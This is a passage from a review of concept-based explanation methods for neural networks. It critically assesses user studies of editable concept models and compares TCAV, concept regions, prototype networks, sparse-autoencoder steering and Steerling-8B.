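About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). The edits people made were mostly sensible. Across the whole group, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong bird concepts and only 5 per cent of the correct ones. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Those who made at least one edit changed about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts. Simulations usually correct every mistake the program checks, so they represent a more diligent user than these participants.

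Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing can improve on a label alone, but this conclusion depends on excluding participants who never edited. In the bird experiment, excluding them raises the editable group's accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly above the label-only group's 79. The comparison is then no longer randomised, because nobody can identify and remove the people in the label-only group who would not have edited.

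The people who never edited may well have been worse at the task regardless of editing. Given the averages, they must have scored between 75 and 80 per cent. People in the fixed-concepts group, who saw the same concepts but could not edit them, scored 82 per cent.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dropping participants who edited nothing had no comparable effect in the email task. Their supplementary tables weaken this reply, since dropping these participants raised the editable group's odds of a correct answer, relative to people without help, by 36 per cent in the bird task and 24 per cent in the email task.

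Comparing photographs gives somewhat better evidence. People with editable concepts were right on 88 per cent of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79 per cent of the others. The difference remained significant among people who edited at least once, so it was not just due to some participants being more careful than others. However, people chose when to edit, and may have done so on the photographs whose features were easiest to see. For the emails, accuracy was about the same with edits (82 per cent) as without (83 per cent).

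In the bird experiment, 130 of the 196 people who failed an attention check were in the no-support group, possibly because they were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. To even out the numbers, Bogani and colleagues assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random. The first 400 alone gave the same results. Only about two fifths of the no-support recruits remained in the analysis. If attentive people are also better at classifying birds, the experiment underestimates how much the model helped.

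Neither experiment found a significant difference in trust between the groups on an eight-question scale. The groups did differ on one question once people who never edited were excluded. Editors were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system outperforms a novice. Finding mistakes in the concepts may have lowered their opinion of the system, or sceptical people may have edited more.

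People's behaviour gives a similar hint. When the model's bird label was right, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject it more often if more of the displayed concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the two groups was significant, but neither group's trend was significant by itself.

### Doctors and blackjack players

An earlier pair of experiments also found little benefit from editing. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The model had 22 concepts and was right on seven of the ten. All the doctors could change concept values with sliders, and half also saw heat maps. The seven who made changes were right 78.6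 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who made none. Both figures are above the model's 70 per cent, but no doctor worked without the model, so it is unclear whether the model helped.

When doctors edited nothing on a photograph, they agreed with the model's label 82 per cent of the time, which was more often than the model was right. When they edited something, they agreed with its original label 66 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues infer that editing helped doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that doctors edited when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with about the right share of labels also helps only if the labels doctors reject are incorrect.

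In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a model read the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that was right 98.9 per cent of the time in tests, and the other half had one that was right 81.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of moves that matched the best strategy and omits the groups that also saw heat maps.

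| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Editable concepts, player edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Editable concepts, player did not edit | 86.6 | 75.7 |

Players with fixed concepts did better than those with only a label, and the difference was significant on a one-sided test. With the accurate model, players with editable concepts scored below those with fixed concepts, whether or not they edited. With the less accurate model, the players who edited did best. But players chose for themselves whether to edit, and across all the groups that could edit, the difference between editors and non-editors was not significant. The results for the accurate model also show that people can rely on a model too little as well as too much. Players who saw only its label could have scored nearly 99 per cent by following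 it, so their main mistake was to reject correct labels.

Furby and colleagues also measured how the edits affected the model's labels. In simulations, correcting concept values usually improves the label. In this study, people's edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the labels generally stayed about as accurate or became worse, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts.

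Many of the edits were probably not meant as corrections. The paper classes 45 of the doctors' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 as adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept repeatedly. In 60 cases, players returned a concept to roughly its original value. Someone exploring how the model reacts may make its label worse and still learn something.

### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

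CW-Net, a system from researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, displays concepts that people cannot change. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) is about how well people can predict what the model will do. CW-Net adds a concept layer to the network that plans the car's path. The layer detects concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use them to choose the path. According to Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 per cent of that of leading planners. Tomov works at Motional and co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

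The researchers put CW-Net in a test car with a safety driver, using an experimental planner with known weaknesses. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist. CW-Net revealed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that an emergency system had applied the brakes and that the planner's own path would have led to a collision. The driver could not have learned this from the car's behaviour, which looked correct.

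These cases show how concepts can correct a wrong belief about a model, but they are individual incidents. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports broader evidence from online simulations based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do. Neither this report nor Tomov's gives the size of the improvement, so the result is hard to compare with other studies.

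### How many concepts people can handle

The sparrow experiment used six concepts because earlier work suggested that long lists overwhelm people. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and showed them ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. A program used their answers to score four possible labels, and the highest-scoring label counted as their prediction of the model's output. A fourth group saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts.

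| What people saw | Concepts recognised, per cent | Seconds per photograph | Model's label predicted, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

People who had more concepts to check took longer and missed more of the concepts present. Their predictions of the model's label were far from perfect, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen photographs for which correct concept values would always give that label. People knew that longer explanations matched the model more often, but when they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64.

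Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on participants' preferences. No participant had to work with 64 concepts, and predictions were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

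Later papers have tended to adopt the limit without testing it again. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares its explanations with the limit and reports that most have eight concepts or fewer, the number it describes as best for human accuracy. But accuracy with eight concepts was 1.2 points higher than with 32, and individual scores varied by more than 20 points. In a user study for *Clarity* (2026), people judged whether the model was right from the displayed concepts alone. The paper describes long lists that mix supporting and opposing concepts as confusing, which suggests that irrelevant concepts are a problem as well as the number of concepts.

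### Why the results differ

Editing concept values could improve accuracy more for the sparrows than for the emails. When Bogani and colleagues gave the email model's label predictor the recorded concept values instead of the model's own, accuracy rose only from 92.3 to about 93 per cent, so even perfect corrections would have made little difference. For the sparrows, the recorded values raised accuracy from 81.4 to 100 per cent.

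Bogani and colleagues emphasise two other differences. The bird concepts were clearer. Two of the researchers labelled the test items separately and agreed on 90 per cent of the bird concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts. People were also less confident about the birds, giving the highest confidence rating to 12 per cent of their answers, compared with 25 per cent for the emails. Because the two tasks differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered most.

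The controls may also have affected the results. Furby and colleagues' sliders let players set a fact such as "the dealer's card is worth ten" to 0.6, which has no obvious meaning. The buttons in the sparrow experiment avoided this problem, but people could only use them to reverse a concept, not to confirm it. Suppose the model detects a striped chest at a strength of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The box is blue, so a user who sees clear stripes has nothing to correct, even though the weak value may have caused a wrong label. Clicking twice restores the value to 0.1.

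The effect of expertise is harder to assess because Furby and colleagues tested only 12 doctors. The standard error of the doctors' average accuracy was 2.4 percentage points. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Explanations in medical terms raised their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, by 2.8 points compared with an AI system that gave no explanations. Furby and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

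The studies of prediction also asked people to do different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants had to find the concepts in the photograph themselves, and their mistakes carried over into their predictions. CW-Net displays the concepts the planner has detected, so the driver only has to read them. CoExplain's editors predicted the behaviour of a model built from their own rules. The volunteers who deleted misleading concepts from whole models did not have to check any concept in a particular photograph.

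## Comparison with other concept-based methods

Building an editable model requires concept labels, retraining or both, and editing had modest benefits in the user studies. Several other methods explain a network through concepts with less effort, although most produce explanations that people can read but not edit.

### Concept directions and concept regions

The best-known method for networks that are already trained is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs some images that show a concept and some that don't, and it returns one score for each pair of concept and class. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, summarise the calculation:

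1. Run both sets of images through the network up to an inner layer, and use a linear classifier to find the direction w that separates their activations, as post-hoc concept bottleneck models do. This direction is the concept activation vector.
2. For a photograph with inner activations h, compute the directional derivative S = w · ∇l_k(h). Here l_k is the rest of the network, from the inner layer to the output for class k, and ∇l_k(h) lists how fast that output rises with each activation.
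3. The TCAV score is the number of photographs of class k with S > 0, divided by the number of photographs of class k.

Suppose the direction for "striped chest" is (0.6, 0.8) and, for one photograph, the slopes of the network's output for species A are 2 and −1. Then S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so a little more "stripedness" would raise the output for A. If S is positive for 70 of 100 photographs of A, the score is 0.7.

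The score depends only on the sign of each slope, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.4. A direction fitted to meaningless groups of images also gets a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the test with random images and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from the random ones. The user can test a new concept at any time by collecting images of it, but the test does not change the network.

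TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary separates images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar show why this assumption can fail even in an accurate network. A layer with two activations might map tigers to (0, 0), zebras to (1, 1), lions to (0, 1) and cows to (1, 0). A straight line can then separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

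Their alternative is a concept activation region, which can have a curved boundary or several separate parts. The idea is that a point belongs to the concept if it lies closer to examples with the concept than to those without it. If closeness is e^(−squared distance), the point (0.9, 1) has an average closeness of 0.58 to the striped animals and 0.40 to the plain ones, so it counts as striped. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary, which avoids comparing each new image with every example. The score for a class, TCAR, is the share of its images that fall inside the region.

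Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two scores with the true share of images in each class that show the concept. The table gives the correlations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR is more faithful than TCAV. However, its test favours TCAR because it compares the scores with human labels, which also record how often a concept is present. TCAV measures whether the output responds to the concept. Nearly all crows have black wings, but a network could recognise crows by their beaks, and a low TCAV score for black wings would then be correct. TCAR, like any detector attached to an inner layer, cannot show whether the network uses a concept.

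The same limit applies to their medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Classifiers fitted to its internal activations recognised the five official cancer grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. The grade was not an input to the network, but doctors calculate it from two scores that were. The result shows that the network kept the information in those scores, and is weaker evidence that it rediscovered the grading system.

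### Concepts that the network or a program finds

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of, whereas automatic concept discovery finds candidate concepts in the images. In the version Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, a program cuts the images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then computes a TCAV score for each group. For species A, one group might contain striped chests and another bird feeders. The user needs no concept labels but has to work out what each group has in common, and some groups have no clear meaning. Like TCAV, the method does not change the network.

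Poeta and colleagues note that clustering can also happen during training, so that the network has to use the concepts it finds. Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, are an early example of a network that learns its own concepts. Their output has the form

Σ θᵢ(x) × hᵢ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i in photograph x and θᵢ(x) is its weight for that photograph. With values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, the score is 1.6. A regulariser keeps the weights nearly constant for similar photographs, so the formula behaves locally like a linear model.

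The decision does pass through these concepts, and a user could in principle overwrite a concept's value. But the concepts have no names, so a user has to interpret each one from the training images in which it is strongest. The weights are also harder to check than those of a linear label predictor, because another part of the network computes a new set for each photograph.

### Explaining by resemblance

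A prototype network avoids names altogether. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs, and it displays the matching pairs. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, each prototype is a short vector. The network finds the patch of the new photograph whose vector is closest to it and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity,

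ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a close match at d² = 0.1 scores 2.4 and a poor one at d² = 2 scores 0.4. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the score for each species. During training, the program periodically replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that there is always a real image part to show.

These networks need only species labels, and the similarities determine the decision. Like a heat map, a displayed pair leaves the user to guess whether the match concerns stripes, colour or shape. The match may even depend on details a person cannot see, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 when they found that traces of image compression can change the similarities.

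A prototype can also show a bird feeder. If the user deletes that prototype, further training on the same photographs may produce another one like it. ProtoPDebug, a 2023 method by Bontempelli and colleagues, lets the user mark such an image part as forbidden, then retrains the network with a penalty equal to the strongest response of any of the species' prototypes to the forbidden parts. The user can also mark a part as valuable, in which case the penalty applies if no prototype responds to it. This suits people who can point at a mistake more easily than they can describe it. Like other feedback about what to ignore, it covers only what the user marks, so the network may still rely on the fence behind a forbidden feeder.

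### Turning features up and down in language models

For language models, much of the work on finding concepts without labels uses sparse autoencoders, which also supply AnyBottle's features. The autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations x as a weighted sum of the directions of its active features. Its training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. Another language model usually names each feature from the texts that activate it. To steer the language model, a user adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while it writes. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5, activations of (1, 2) become (4, 6).

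In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler ways of making a model write about a concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that omits the concept gets 0. A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in existing text.

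| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.62 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by name | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
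| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The linear probe, which is essentially a concept activation vector, detects concepts almost perfectly but is among the worst methods for steering a network to produce them. Using labelled texts to choose the autoencoder's feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept may therefore not control it, so editing a network along the directions that TCAV finds may not have the intended effect.

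Prompting scored about 1.07 on the larger model and 0.71 on the smaller one, while the autoencoders scored about 0.17 on both. The gap between prompting and the autoencoders may be even wider for current models, which follow instructions far better than Gemma 2.

AxBench took its concepts from automatically written feature names, and concedes that poor names explain part of the autoencoders' result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by renaming the features. They recorded how often each feature was active in posts from the Stack Exchange forums, matched features to the tags users had given those posts, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. With these features, steering the larger Gemma model scored about as high on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench.

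This is a large improvement, but the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, so it is not directly comparable. The selection also favours the autoencoder, because Jørgensen and Hansen start from features that match some tag well, whereas AxBench starts from a concept and searches for a way to produce it. A user who wants one particular concept may find no such feature. Prompting still scored higher, although the paper's full title says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for confirming what a feature does but less useful in a product.

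Two other papers report better results on narrower tasks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) found a single feature linked to reasoning and steered the model with it, reducing its strength with each word because a constant strength often made the model repeat itself. This method outperformed steering with the difference between average activations on mathematics problems and matched it on a test of following instructions.

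Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, had models write a question of one of seven types, such as causes, evidence or alternatives, about a given topic. On the larger Gemma model, steering with a combination of 100 features produced the intended type more often than a prompt did for five of the seven types. But Morise reports the best result for each type from 34 combinations of settings, which favours steering. Stronger steering also made the questions less fluent.

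Autoencoders can be trained without labels, but using them for reliable control still requires labels. Morise used at least 10,000 sample questions of each type to design the steering, and Jørgensen and Hansen relied on forum users' tags. Morise's edit also changes 100 features at once, so a person could hardly review it by reading the features' names.

### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, takes the opposite approach and trains a language model with concepts from the start. It released an 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026 and introduced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026). All the results below come from the company's own technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published that June.

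The concept layer sits just before the model's final layer. It splits the activations h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of the directions of named concepts, u is the same for concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of three contributions. There are 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples of what the unnamed ones respond to, such as British spelling or the word "you" in six languages.

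People could not label enough text for this by hand, so a language model tagged millions of documents. A program grouped the 14 million different tags into concepts, and a language model named them. A smaller model trained on the results then labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In a blind test, people rated how well each name fitted the words typical of its concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72. These ratings are good evidence that the names make sense for the labelled text, but the test did not check whether they match what the model's concept values encode.

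Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for 88 per cent of the contributions to the model's word scores, a figure that combines named and unnamed concepts. For example, if a word's score of 5.0 consists of 2.5 from named concepts, 1.7 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the remainder, the concept layer accounts for 84 per cent of the score, but named concepts account for only half. The sum is exact, but a person can understand only part of it, as in the hybrid concept bottleneck models that pass on unnamed values.

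A user can strengthen a concept without retraining by adding its direction to the activations. This steering worked less well than expected after the main training run. On 72 randomly chosen concepts, it scored 1.07 out of 2 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the text. Prompting scored 0.91 and 1.59, so its harmonic mean was higher (1.16 against 1.02). About a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such edits from training, and included them in four short phases of a further run. The harmonic mean for steering then rose to 1.15. Guide Labs compares this only with the earlier steering result, so it is unclear whether steering caught up with prompting, which may also have improved.

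The effect of Steerling-8B's concept layer on performance is hard to isolate. On seven standard tests, the model averaged 51.6 per cent, while six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the concept layer from that of shorter training. In a more controlled experiment, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with the amount of computation. The largest of those runs used less than a hundredth of Steerling-8B's computation.

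### The methods side by side

The table compares the designs. "Class labels" means labels for the task itself, such as the species.

| Method | Labels needed | Does the decision pass through the explanation? | What a person can edit | Place of rules | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Example images of each concept | No | Nothing in the network | None | The direction may stand for something correlated with the concept |
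| Concept activation regions | Example images of each concept | No | Nothing in the network | None | Presence of a concept mistaken for its use |
| Automatic concept discovery | Class labels | No | Nothing in the network | None | Groups without a clear meaning |
| Self-explaining networks | Class labels | Yes | Concept values, in principle | None | Unnamed concepts, with weights that differ between inputs |
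| Prototype networks | Class labels | Yes | Prototypes, followed by retraining | None | Matches that people cannot see or interpret |
| Sparse autoencoders | None for training, but labels help in choosing features | Not in normal use | Strength of a feature | None | Weak control and less fluent text |
| Steerling-8B | Machine-made concept labels | Partly | Strength of a concept | None | Much of the output may come from unnamed parts |
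| Concept bottleneck models | Concept and class labels | Yes | Concept values; weights if the label predictor is linear | Optional, as a tree or a rule loss | Leakage and incomplete concept sets |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck models | Example images or concept names, and class labels | Yes, but only partly in hybrids | Weights of concepts | None | Deleted information returns through related concepts |
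| Tree-regularised networks | Class labels | No, the tree imitates the network | Strength of the penalty and choice of regions | A tree extracted after training | The tree and the network disagree on some inputs |
| CoExplain | Class labels and a user's tree | No, but the network starts as a copy of the tree | Tests, thresholds and branches | The user's tree guides training | Retraining can restore a false cue |

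Few experiments compare methods from different rows of the table, so it cannot be used to rank them. AxBench is the broadest comparison, but it covers only language models. Tests of tree regularisation mostly used medical records, and the CoExplain study used small tabular datasets. Concept bottleneck models, concept activation regions and prototype networks have all been tested on the same bird photographs, but the results cannot be compared directly because Crabbé and van der Schaar report correlations with human labels, while the studies of concept bottleneck models report accuracy in identifying species.

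### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what the user wants to do with the explanation. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether a trained network responds to stripes can use TCAV, which needs a few hundred images and does not change the network. Fitting a concept region as well is a useful check on the TCAV score. If the region recognises stripes much better than TCAV's flat boundary does, there is no single direction for stripes and the score is unreliable. If she has no particular concept in mind, automatic discovery can find some for her to test.

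A concept bottleneck model is the right choice for correcting predictions for individual photographs, provided that the concept list nearly determines the species and training has prepared the model for partial corrections. A post-hoc model requires fewer resources for removing a misleading concept from all predictions, as long as someone checks the other classes afterwards. A prototype network with feedback is a better fit when the problem is easier to point out in an image than to name.

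An expert who can state a rule could use CoExplain on a table with a few attributes, but an ordinary decision tree is worth trying first because it may be accurate enough and does not have to imitate a network. Tree regularisation makes sense when the network is clearly more accurate than such a tree and the expert only needs to read the network's rules.

With a language model, a prompt is the first thing to try. Steering a feature is more useful to a researcher who wants to find out what the feature does, since changing it directly tests its effect. A built-in concept layer is an option mainly for organisations that train their own models, because it must be present from early in training to shape what the model learns.
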